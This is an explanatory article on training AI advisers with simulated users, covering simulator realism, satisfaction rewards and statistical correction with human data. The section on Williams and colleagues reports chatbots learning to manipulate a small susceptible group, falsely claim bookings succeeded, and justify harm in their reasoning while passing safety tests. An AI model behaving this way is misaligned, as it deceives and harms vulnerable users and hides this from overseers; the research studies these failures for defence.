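The assistant trained with the role-playing simulator raised its score from 68.5 to 88.5 out of 100 when tested on that same simulator. People preferred its replies to the untrained assistant's only about half the time. The interval around that rate is consistent with a small real improvement, but not with one nearly as large as the developer would have seen in simulation.

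People liked that assistant's complete drafts and clean structure but often found its writing stiff and too full of bullet points, which suggests it had learned these habits. They described the assistant trained with the fine-tuned simulator as more personal and more aware of the context, though some found its responses too long or too literary when they wanted something brief.

The study is a better test of single replies than of whole conversations. After each choice, the conversation continued from the reply the person had picked, so an assistant often had to build on its rival's text. The study would probably have missed the benefits of a strategy that needs several turns to work.

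### Personas, size and tasks where little changed

Suh and colleagues also tested all the assistants on WildBench, a set of 1,024 difficult conversations taken from WildChat. The assistant writes the final reply in each, and LLM judges check the reply against about 11 requirements written for that conversation. The judges were different from those used in training.

| Simulated user in training | Requirements met | Wins against untrained assistant |
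|---|---|---|
| None (untrained) | 51.1% | – |
| Role-playing | 53.6% | 55.4% |
| Role-playing, real openings | 56.6% | 59.9% |
| Role-playing, real openings and personas | 57.7% | 61.3% |
| Fine-tuned | 61.5% | 68.4% |

The researchers conclude that more realistic role-playing helps but doesn't close the gap. Most of the improvement came from real openings. In a direct comparison, the assistant trained with personas beat the one trained with real openings alone 51.0% of the time, with a margin of error of 2.8 points, so the personas may have added nothing.

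Larger models weren't reliably better role-playing simulators. The original 14-billion-parameter model gave 57.7%, a newer model of the same size gave 57.5%, and a 32-billion-parameter model gave 59.2%. Neither replacement differed significantly from the original. Fine-tuned simulators did improve with size, from 60.7% with 7 billion parameters to 61.5% with 14 billion and 64.8% with 32 billion. The researchers' explanation is that a stronger chat model writes more fluently without becoming more like a person, while a larger fine-tuned model predicts real users' messages better.

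The type of simulator made no significant difference on maths and coding. The largest differences were in creative writing, role-play and editing, where the assistant trained with the fine-tuned simulator met 12.9, 11.8 and 10.2 percentage points more of the requirements, respectively, than the one trained with basic role-playing. Maths and coding tasks usually have a right answer, so the result depends mainly on the assistant's ability to find it. Personal advice is probably closer to the open-ended tasks, where an assistant has more to learn from its user's reactions and can therefore learn more of the wrong things from an inaccurate simulator.

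The assistant trained with the fine-tuned simulator beat the one trained with basic role-playing 63.9% of the time on WildBench and 57.3% of the time in the study with people. WildBench may favour the fine-tuned simulator because both come from WildChat, although the researchers kept the test conversations separate.

Another comparison shows that a simulated user has to be fairly good to be worth using at all. Suh and colleagues trained another assistant without a simulator, by having it write single replies to real conversation histories, which the same judges scored. It met 61.0% of the WildBench requirements, beat every assistant trained with role-playing, and roughly tied with the one trained with the fine-tuned simulator. WildBench suits this method, since it also asks for one reply to a fixed history. In full simulated conversations, the assistant trained with the fine-tuned simulator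 scored 0.9 to 2.2 points out of 100 higher than the simulator-free one. The researchers didn't test the simulator-free assistant with people.

### Meeting a different simulated user

A developer can test whether an assistant has adapted to one simulated user's habits by pairing it with another. Suh and colleagues tested each assistant with all four simulators and with a fifth, which they had fine-tuned on later conversations with newer chatbots and had not used to train the assistants. The table gives the judges' average scores out of 100. Scores are comparable only within a row, because some simulated users are easier to please than others.

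| Simulated user in the test | Untrained | Trained with role-playing | + real openings | + personas | Trained with fine-tuned |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Role-playing | 68.5 | 88.5 | 87.6 | 87.6 | 88.7 |
| + real openings | 63.3 | 82.9 | 86.8 | 86.3 | 87.5 |
| + personas | 63.1 | 79.8 | 82.0 | 83.8 | 84.8 |
| Fine-tuned | 60.9 | 72.9 | 78.2 | 80.3 | 82.5 |
| Fine-tuned, held out | 61.1 | 73.0 | 74.7 | 76.8 | 82.8 |

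When tested with the basic role-playing user, the assistant trained with basic role-playing and the one trained with the fine-tuned simulator score almost the same, 88.5 and 88.7. With the held-out user, their scores differ by almost ten points. A developer who trained and tested with the same role-playing simulator, as in much earlier work, would have missed this difference.

The gap between the assistant trained with real openings and the one trained with the fine-tuned simulator also grew in longer conversations with the fine-tuned user. Both assistants scored lower as these conversations got longer, but the scores of the one trained with real openings fell faster. With the role-playing user, the gap stayed about the same regardless of length.

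The held-out simulator ranks all the assistants in the same order as WildBench does, but it exaggerates how much they improved. It scores the assistant trained with basic role-playing 11.9 points higher than the untrained one, although people didn't prefer it. Some of that gain may come from using the same judges in training and in this test. An assistant can learn to score well with two particular judges, just as it can with one simulated user, so changing only the user doesn't remove that error.

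### Paying the assistant in satisfaction

In Suh and colleagues' experiment, the simulated user only writes messages. *Training User Simulators with Latent Intrinsic Feedback*, published in October 2026, also uses the simulated user's own satisfaction as the reward. Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro first read WildChat conversations and inferred from each new message what the user had thought of the previous reply. It recorded this as a short private thought, a rating from 1 to 5 and a few labels. A smaller model, the simulator, then learned to produce these before writing the user's next message.

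The researchers trained Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct with several simulated users, each with 4 billion parameters, and tested the results on WildBench.

| Simulated user in training | Source of the reward | Requirements met |
|---|---|---|
| None (untrained) | – | 28.8% |
| Role-playing | Outside judge | 39.8% |
| Role-playing | Its own rating | 40.5% |
| Fine-tuned, messages only | Outside judge | 40.6% |
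| Fine-tuned, with ratings | Outside judge | 41.1% |
| Fine-tuned, with ratings | Its own rating | 41.4% |

The simulator's own ratings worked about as well as the judge's, given that results varied by up to a point between repeated samples from the same assistant. Using the simulator's ratings also cut the estimated computation by 55%, because no separate judge had to read each reply.

The type of simulator mattered much less in the October experiment than in the earlier one by Suh and colleagues. In the October experiment, with an outside judge, switching from role-playing to fine-tuning on messages raised the score by 0.8 points. When Suh and colleagues trained an assistant from the same 1.5-billion-parameter model, the comparable switch, from role-playing with real openings to the fine-tuned simulator, raised the score from 37.8% to 42.9%. The October experiment's smaller simulators could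 explain the difference, as could its shorter conversations, which had at most three turns instead of five and so gave errors less time to accumulate.

The simulator's ratings agree only loosely with people's. On the 909 conversations that Dou and colleagues collected, the simulator's average rating correlated with the real user's at 0.38, compared with 0.24 for a role-playing simulator of the same size. If the ratings roughly follow a bell curve, the simulator would rank a random pair of conversations in the same order as real users about 63% of the time. The correlation was 0.44 for maths tutoring and 0.27 for document writing, and larger simulators did hardly any better overall.

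The simulator also complained too rarely. On held-out conversations, its messages contained a complaint at only 55% of the points where real users had complained. Because Gemini inferred each rating from the user's next message, replies after which the user left have no rating. An adviser trained this way gets little feedback about the replies that make people give up.

Nobody tested these assistants with people. Gemini produced the ratings used to train the simulator and judged the final WildBench replies, so the results could partly reflect Gemini's preferences. WildBench's checklists were not designed to show whether an assistant had learned to win approval dishonestly.

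### Manipulating two users in a hundred

*On Targeted Manipulation and Deception When Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback* (Williams, Carroll and colleagues, 2024) tested this earlier by training Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a chat model that had already had safety training, on the approval of simulated users. The users sought emotional support, help with a booking, advice on a risky choice or an opinion on politics. A second language model played each user and rated the replies from 1 to 10. Each round of training used the highest-rated sixteenth of conversations as good examples and the lowest-rated sixteenth as bad ones.

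Manipulation appeared within a few rounds. The chatbot learned to encourage harmful habits when the user wanted permission, and to leave out the drawbacks of a risky choice. In the booking task, the tool always failed and the user couldn't see this, so the chatbot learned to claim that the booking had gone through. Gemma 2 models of up to 27 billion parameters also learned harmful behaviour.

At first, all the simulated users rewarded harmful encouragement. The researchers then made the emotional-support task more realistic by having most users reward sound advice and only a small group reward harmful encouragement. Even when that group was 2% of users, the chatbot learned to manipulate those users while giving everyone else appropriate advice.

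Some invented ratings show how a small minority of users can make manipulation raise an adviser's score. Suppose susceptible users give harmful encouragement a 9 and honest advice a 5, while everyone else gives encouragement a 3 and honest advice a 7. If 2% of users are susceptible, honest advice for everyone earns an average of 6.96, and encouragement for everyone earns 3.12. Encouraging only the susceptible users earns 7.04. The adviser therefore scores best by being honest with everyone unless it can tell which users are susceptible and manipulate only them. Doing so raises the average by only 0.08, so a developer watching the score would hardly notice.

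The chatbot could tell the users apart because it had a short profile of each one, with traits such as being easily convinced. It also learned to target users when their profiles differed only in favourite colour. In another version, the users' first messages were identical and the chatbot had to work out from the conversation who was susceptible. It behaved harmfully in 75% of conversations with susceptible users and 20% of those with others. Deleting personality descriptions from an adviser's memory would therefore not remove the problem.

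### Remedies that moved the problem

Williams and colleagues first tried mixing ordinary safety examples into every round of training. This reduced the harmful behaviour only slightly, even when safety examples made up 75% of the data. But it improved the chatbot's scores on standard safety tests, so a developer could easily have thought the model was safer than it was.

GPT-4o-mini then read the training conversations and removed the harmful ones. The four versions tested included one that gave a graded harm score and one that used the removed conversations as bad examples. Filtering often helped, but no version was best everywhere. In the booking task, filtering stopped the chatbot from claiming false success, but the chatbot learned to talk the user out of booking instead. This harm was more difficult for the filter to detect and would be harder for a real customer to notice. In other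 tasks, the chatbot still became harmful after training only on borderline conversations that the filter had let through.

Standard tests of flattery and toxic language often showed no change after training. When only 2% of users were susceptible, the trained chatbot scored the same as the original, because the tests didn't contain the cues that set off its harmful replies. An LLM judge that read the chatbot's conversations with the training users could detect open encouragement of harm, but it often missed subtle steering.

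When the researchers had the chatbot write out its reasoning before replying, it almost always justified harmful replies as good for the user, even though training had never rewarded the reasoning itself. A reviewer reading that reasoning would rarely have found an admission of bad intent.

Later work found the same incentive in a milder setting. Liang and colleagues trained shopping chatbots on simulated customers' immediate ratings, and the chatbots learned to make false claims that misled real people. Hindsight feedback removed most of the harm.

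### What simulated victims prove

The experiment by Williams and colleagues does not measure how many people would reward harmful encouragement, because the researchers chose that share themselves. They also made the booking tool fail every time, and in the advice task they had users who took the risk then have a good experience, which raised their later ratings. The researchers call parts of this setup unrealistic and say they aimed to show that such behaviour can emerge, not to estimate how often it would.

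The experiment does show that ordinary training can produce manipulation if manipulation is rewarded. Nobody showed the chatbot how to manipulate. It started from a model that almost never gave manipulative replies, but a few appeared by chance among its samples, and training made them more frequent because they scored well. The argument requires only that a few real users approve of advice that harms them, and it is hard to believe that none do.

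It is less clear how quickly this would happen with real feedback. The simulated users rated every reply, and the researchers calculated each rating as an average over all the scores the model might have given, which removes much of the randomness. Real users give feedback only occasionally and for many different reasons. With 2% of users susceptible and few of them giving feedback, the signal might be too weak to learn from, though a service with millions of users would collect a lot of feedback. The researchers found no increase in harm when they extended conversations to as many as ten turns, but they attribute this to unstable training and expect better training methods to make manipulation more effective.

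Evidence that people can be fooled comes from concurrent work by Wen and colleagues, which Williams and colleagues cite. Language models trained on human feedback learned to mislead the people who judged their factual and coding answers. Those judges were paid evaluators, and the models had no information about them individually. A user who tells an adviser about their debts and fears gives it much more information it could use to mislead them.

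If simulated users are more gullible than real people, the adviser may learn tricks that most people would see through, and the measured harm will be too high. If they are less gullible, the adviser gets no reward for manipulating them during training, and the developer learns nothing about what would happen once the adviser is trained on real users' feedback.

### Varied users, unfamiliar users and real ones

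One defence is to train with several simulated users at once. In the flattery example, suppose a second simulator scores flattery correctly. The average measured reward for a flattering reply is then 0.55, less than the 0.6 for a candid reply, so training favours candour. Robotics researchers use a similar method, varying friction and other physical properties in simulation so that a robot doesn't depend on any one setting.

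This works only if the simulators make different mistakes. Two chat models that both overrate flattery by 0.3 would still favour flattery. In the experiment by Suh and colleagues, the personas all came from one model and added little. The researchers also note that AI systems trained together can develop conventions that fail when a person replaces one of them. They cite Carroll and colleagues, who trained a system with a model that imitated human players of the cooperative cooking game Overcooked and found that the system could coordinate with real players.

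Developers can also screen simulators before training. Suh and colleagues compared nine measures of realism with how well the trained assistants did. The useful measures included how closely the lengths and meanings of messages matched people's, and whether the simulator ended the conversation when the person had. Average word length and capitalisation didn't predict how well the assistants did. The role-playing simulators almost never ended a conversation.

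Simulating fewer turns reduces the error. At ε = 0.1, the gap can be as large as 0.2 over two turns, compared with 0.5 over five. Suh and colleagues suggest starting each short simulation from a point in a real conversation. Like CollabLLM's short window, these simulations don't reward questions that help only later in the conversation. Suh and colleagues also propose periodically retraining the simulator on new conversations between people and the partly trained assistant, so that it learns how people react to the assistant's new habits.

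Testing with a held-out simulator takes little enough compute to do throughout training. If the score with the training simulator keeps rising while the held-out score stalls, the assistant is probably learning the training simulator's quirks. The developer should avoid choosing between many versions on the held-out score, because the winner will tend to be one whose held-out score is too high. The held-out simulator should also be built from different data and, ideally, a different model than the training simulator. In the May experiment, it was trained on later conversations, but these were still chats with OpenAI's models that people had agreed to share.

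Tests with people catch errors that all the simulators share, and even a small test can catch a general failure. In the study with 283 people, each comparison involved at least 90 participants, who received $10 each. One comparison, with about $900 in participant payments, showed that 20 points of simulated improvement had brought no clear benefit. A developer could repeat such a test at several points in training.

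A test of this size would probably miss manipulation aimed at a small group. Among 90 people, a group that makes up 2% of the population would have fewer than two members on average, and none in 16% of tests. A developer would need 1,000 participants to expect 20 from this group. Their ratings wouldn't reveal the manipulation either, because they approve of the harmful advice. Someone has to read the conversations, starting with those of users who seem most dependent on the adviser, and check what happened to those users afterwards.

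## Correcting simulated results with data from people

A small test with people can catch a failing adviser, and it can also correct the results of a much larger simulated test. If simulated users complete the same cases as the people, the developer can measure the simulator's average error and subtract it from the larger test's results. Statisticians call this method prediction-powered inference. *The Mixed Subjects Design* (Broska, Howes and van Loon, 2025) applies it to social-science experiments, treating people as the gold standard and a language model's answers as extra observations that may be informative.

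Suppose people and simulated users both complete n cases, and simulated users alone complete another N. Write Y for the human result in a case (1 if the person followed the advice, 0 if not) and f for the simulated result. Then

corrected uptake = average of f over the N cases + average of (Y − f) over the n cases

In an invented test, 100 of 200 people follow the advice. Simulated users follow it in 110 of the same 200 cases and in 57% of 10,000 others. The simulator overstates uptake by 5 points in the 200 shared cases, so the corrected uptake is 57 − 5 = 52%. This estimate is right on average however inaccurate the simulator is, because the simulator's average error is the same in both sets of cases, apart from chance.

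Chen, Guo and Li (2026), in *Power Analysis for Prediction-Powered Inference*, give the variance of this estimate, which is

Var(f) / N + Var(Y − f) / n

More simulated cases shrink the first term cheaply. The second term depends on how much the simulator's error varies from case to case, and only a better simulator or data from more people can reduce it.

### Weighting the simulator

A poor simulator can make the corrected estimate less precise than one based on people alone. Suppose people and simulated users each follow the advice half of the time but make the same decision in only 65% of cases. Then the variance of the difference between their decisions, Var(Y − f), is 0.35, while the variance of people's decisions, Var(Y), is 0.25. Even with unlimited simulated cases, the corrected estimate from 200 people is about as precise as an estimate from 143 people without the simulator.

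*PPI++* (2023) avoids this by giving the simulated results a weight, λ:

corrected uptake = average of Y + λ × (average of f over the N cases − average of f over the n cases)

A weight of 0 ignores the simulator, and a weight of 1 gives the first formula. The weight that minimises the variance is

λ = Cov(Y, f) / [(1 + n/N) × Var(f)]

In the invented test, suppose the person and the simulated user made the same decision in 180 of the 200 cases (95 in which both followed the advice and 85 in which neither did). The best weight is 0.79, and the corrected uptake is 50 + 0.79 × (57 − 55) = 51.6%. With the best weight, the variance becomes

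Var(Y)/n × [1 − ρ² × N/(n + N)]

where ρ is the correlation between Y and f across cases. When N is much larger than n, the estimate is about as precise as one from n / (1 − ρ²) people, a number called the effective sample size.

### What 200 people are worth

The table applies the formula to 200 people with uptake near 50%. The agreement column assumes that simulated users also follow the advice about half the time.

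| Correlation | Same decision as the person | 95% interval | Effective sample size |
|---|---|---|---|
| No simulator | – | ±6.9 points | 200 |
| 0.3 | 65% of cases | ±6.6 points | 220 |
| 0.5 | 75% | ±6.0 points | 267 |
| 0.8 | 90% | ±4.2 points | 556 |

These numbers hold only if the supply of simulated cases is practically unlimited. At a correlation of 0.8, 10,000 simulated cases give an effective sample of 537, and 1,000 give 429.

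The gain in precision depends on how well the simulator predicts which people will follow the advice. A simulator that writes stilted messages and overstates everyone's chance of following the advice by 20 points can still add a lot of precision, because the correction removes the constant error. Realistic messages and an exactly correct average uptake do not improve precision if the simulator's decisions are unrelated to those of the people it simulates.

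The formula needs the correlation between single conversations, noise included, so a developer also can't use the correlation from a study that averaged its results first. Dou and colleagues found a correlation of 0.77 for maths tutoring, which would give a sample of 200 people an effective size of 491, but they compared group averages, which smooth out the noise in single conversations.

That noise limits even a perfect simulator. Suppose that in half of the cases 70% of people follow the advice, and in the other half 30% do. A simulator that predicted these probabilities exactly would have a correlation of only 0.4 with individual decisions, so adding it to data from 200 people would give the precision of 238 people. If it instead simulated one yes-or-no decision per case, with the correct probabilities, the correlation would fall to 0.16 and the precision to that of 205 people. Running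 each case several times and averaging the simulated decisions recovers most of this loss.

Dou and colleagues paid 9 cents for a simulated maths conversation and $5.33 for a human one. At those prices, 10,200 simulated conversations cost $918. They add as much precision as spending $1,800 on more people if the correlation is 0.8, but only as much as spending about $100 if it is 0.3. At the lower correlation, a developer who doesn't need the simulations for anything else would do better to recruit more people.

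### Same cases, same people, same adviser

The correction is valid only if the cases people complete are drawn at random from the same population as the simulated ones. If people complete only cases about back pain, the developer learns nothing about the simulator's error on cases about changing jobs.

The people must also come from the population that the developer cares about, because data from crowd workers corrects the simulation towards crowd workers. *This human study did not involve human subjects* (Hullman, Broska and colleagues, 2026) describes a method for samples that don't match the target population. The method reweights the participants and models their answers, and it remains valid if either step is right.

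The human data must measure the same outcome that the simulation is meant to estimate. If people are asked right after the conversation whether they intend to follow the advice, the correction adjusts simulated uptake to match their stated intentions, not what they do three weeks later.

A fine-tuned simulator will look too accurate on the human data it learned from, so the developer needs separate data to correct its results. *Valid Survey Simulations with Limited Human Data* (Krsteski, Russo and colleagues, 2025) compares different ways of dividing 1,000 human survey responses between fine-tuning and correction. The error was lowest with 200 responses for fine-tuning and 800 for correction.

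### When the correction expires

The average of Y − f is the simulator's error on the replies of one version of the adviser. Further training changes the replies, which changes the error. In the earlier example of an adviser that learns to flatter, the correction before training was −0.015. Using that correction after training would lower the simulated score from 0.70 to 0.685, although the real value was 0.40. The calculated interval would be as narrow as before, because it covers only the chance error in choosing the cases.

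The weight λ is safer to reuse than the average difference, because an outdated difference makes the estimate wrong. The estimate is right on average for any weight chosen in advance, so an outdated weight only makes it less precise.

Better simulators may make a correction last longer, but they can't stop it from expiring. One of the simulators that Tennenholtz and colleagues trained receives the assistant's system prompt (the developer's standing instructions) so that it can respond sensibly to assistants it wasn't trained on. Reinforcement learning changes an adviser's weights but usually not its system prompt, so the prompt would give such a simulator no sign that the adviser had changed.

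The developer therefore needs new human results during training, and larger samples can detect smaller changes in the simulator's error. If people and simulated users disagree in 10% of cases, a sample of 200 measures the simulator's average error to within about 4 percentage points. Comparing samples of that size from before and after some training will usually detect a change in the error of 9 points or more. Samples of 50 will usually detect only a change of 17 points or more, so many small checks can miss a steady drift.

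A developer with 800 participants might use 200 before training, 200 at each of two points during training and 200 on the version meant for release. Checking when the simulated score rises is better than checking after a fixed number of training steps, since the rise can come from real progress or from growing error. If the second sample shows that most of the rise is error, the developer can return to the earlier version and fix the simulator before using the remaining participants.

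The last sample should consist of new people, because when a version is chosen for its high corrected score, that score is often partly due to a favourable sample.

### Comparing two advisers

Comparing two advisers is easier than measuring either one if the simulator errs equally for both. Suppose 50% of people follow adviser A's recommendations and 45% follow adviser B's. A simulator that overestimates both rates by 10 percentage points still gives the correct 5-point difference, without any human data.

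Suppose B asks many questions, and the simulated users answer all of them patiently while some real people leave. The simulator might then give 60% for A and 65% for B, which reverses the ranking. If the developer tests only A with people, they would subtract 10 points from both and still conclude that B leads, by 55% to 50%. They have to test both advisers with people to find that the simulator's error is 10 points for A and 20 for B. The same problem arises with any behavior that the simulator rewards too much, such as sounding confident or writing long plans.

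Without a simulator, a study needs about 390 people per adviser for the usual 80% chance of detecting a real difference of 10 percentage points when uptake is near 50%. With a simulator, it needs about 140 per adviser if the simulator's correlation with people is 0.8 for both advisers, and about 250 if the correlation is 0.8 for one and 0.3 for the other. *Introduction to Mixed-Subjects Designs with the mixedsubjects Package* (van Loon and Kanopka, 2026) recommends a separate weight for each condition when the quality of the predictions differs between conditions.

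Their software also uses the fact that simulated users, unlike people, can meet both advisers as if for the first time. Each person uses one adviser, but the simulator runs every case with both, so differences between cases partly cancel. In an invented example with a budget of $5,000, at $5 per person and 1 cent per prediction, the software recommends 970 people and 7,500 simulated cases. The result is about as precise as one from 1,900 people alone. However, the example's predictions correlate with people's answers at roughly 0.64 and 0.77, far better than published studies suggest.

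Simulated users with identical instructions can also differ depending on which adviser they talk to. *The Illusion of Intervention* (Lin, Yun and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a simulated 30-year-old man who talks separately to two health coaches, one of them technical. With the technical coach he may start to act like a serious athlete, and with the other like someone less active. If he reports more satisfaction with the second coach, that coach may be better, or the simulated man may have become easier to please.

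Lin and colleagues tested this with simulated users who asked for a book or film recommendation. The assistant praised the title in one condition and criticized it in the other, and each simulated user then gave its race, citizenship and political views. A conversation about a film can't change these in a real person, but in most of the models the answers differed between the two conditions. As the researchers fixed more of the simulated user's attributes in advance, the estimated effect of the assistant changed at first and then settled. In a related survey experiment, fixing general attributes such as income and region sometimes made the mismatch worse, while fixing answers to questions about the topic itself usually reduced it.

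A developer can check, without recruiting any people, whether the adviser changes the background of the simulated user. After a conversation about back pain, for example, the developer could ask the simulated user how often it exercised last year, which the advice can't have affected. If the answers differ between two advisers by more than chance, the comparison is partly between different simulated people. Finding no difference is weaker evidence, because the questions may miss the attribute that changed.

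### Published gains

Broska and colleagues added 100,000 decisions predicted by a language model to 10,000 human decisions in moral dilemmas. Hullman and colleagues report that this raised the effective sample size to at most 11,275. Each simulated decision was therefore worth at most about one-eightieth of a human one. The formula gives that effective sample size when the correlation is about 0.35.

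Krsteski and colleagues used 100 human responses to correct simulated answers to three survey questions, on diet, living standards and the US Supreme Court. Four simulation methods had average errors of 35% to 86% before correction and 3% to 5% after. Most of this improvement probably came from the 100 people, because the correction gave the simulated answers average weights of only 0.05 to 0.3. Adding the simulated answers increased the effective sample size by an average of 2% to 7%, depending on the simulation method, and by 14% at best, for the diet question. When the weight was fixed at 1, the estimates were less precise than those from the 100 people alone. The gains shrank as the number of people rose from 50 to 200.

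Both applications concern survey answers or single decisions made without talking to an adviser. *Mind the Sim2Real Gap in User Simulation for Agentic Tasks* has data closer to what the method needs for simulated users, because people and simulators completed the same tasks with the same assistant. Researchers could also use these data to measure how well each simulator predicts whether a particular person will succeed.

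### Objections

Hullman and colleagues ask whether a researcher with enough human data to estimate the simulator's error reliably would be satisfied with the human data alone. Given the gains published so far, the answer will often be yes. They see a better case for correcting simulated results where stakes are high and budgets are tight, as in health research. They also doubt that better models will remove the limit on these gains, since people often answer the same question differently when asked again.

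Trusting a simulator because it is accurate can also lead to wrong conclusions. Hullman and colleagues cite a test in which predicted labels were 90% accurate, but using them in place of human labels biased the estimate by roughly 30%, and the 95% intervals contained the true value only about 40% of the time. The errors were related to what the researchers wanted to measure. A developer using an accurate simulated user could get biased results in the same way if most of its errors occurred with the adviser that asks questions.

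An estimate can be correct overall but wrong for some groups. When Krsteski and colleagues applied one overall correction to the diet survey, the error fell in six of the seven groups they examined but rose from 4.6% to 7.3% for women. A developer who needs reliable figures for older users or people in debt has to recruit enough of them to correct each group's results separately.

For training, the most serious limitation is that the method corrects the average but not the individual simulated answers. An adviser in training gets a reward for each conversation, and a correct average doesn't show which conversations should get higher rewards. Subtracting 5 points from every reward has no effect in GRPO, which compares each reward with the group's average.

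Hullman and colleagues describe a variant that could help. A second model learns from the matched cases to predict the simulator's error in each new case, and the researcher subtracts that prediction from the simulated result. Applied to rewards, this could lower the scores of flattering replies and leave those of candid ones unchanged. But the second model needs enough human data to learn where the simulator goes wrong, and its data cover only people's reactions to earlier versions of the adviser. Training would then favour replies for which the second model fails to predict the simulator's error, so the developer would have to keep updating it with new human results.
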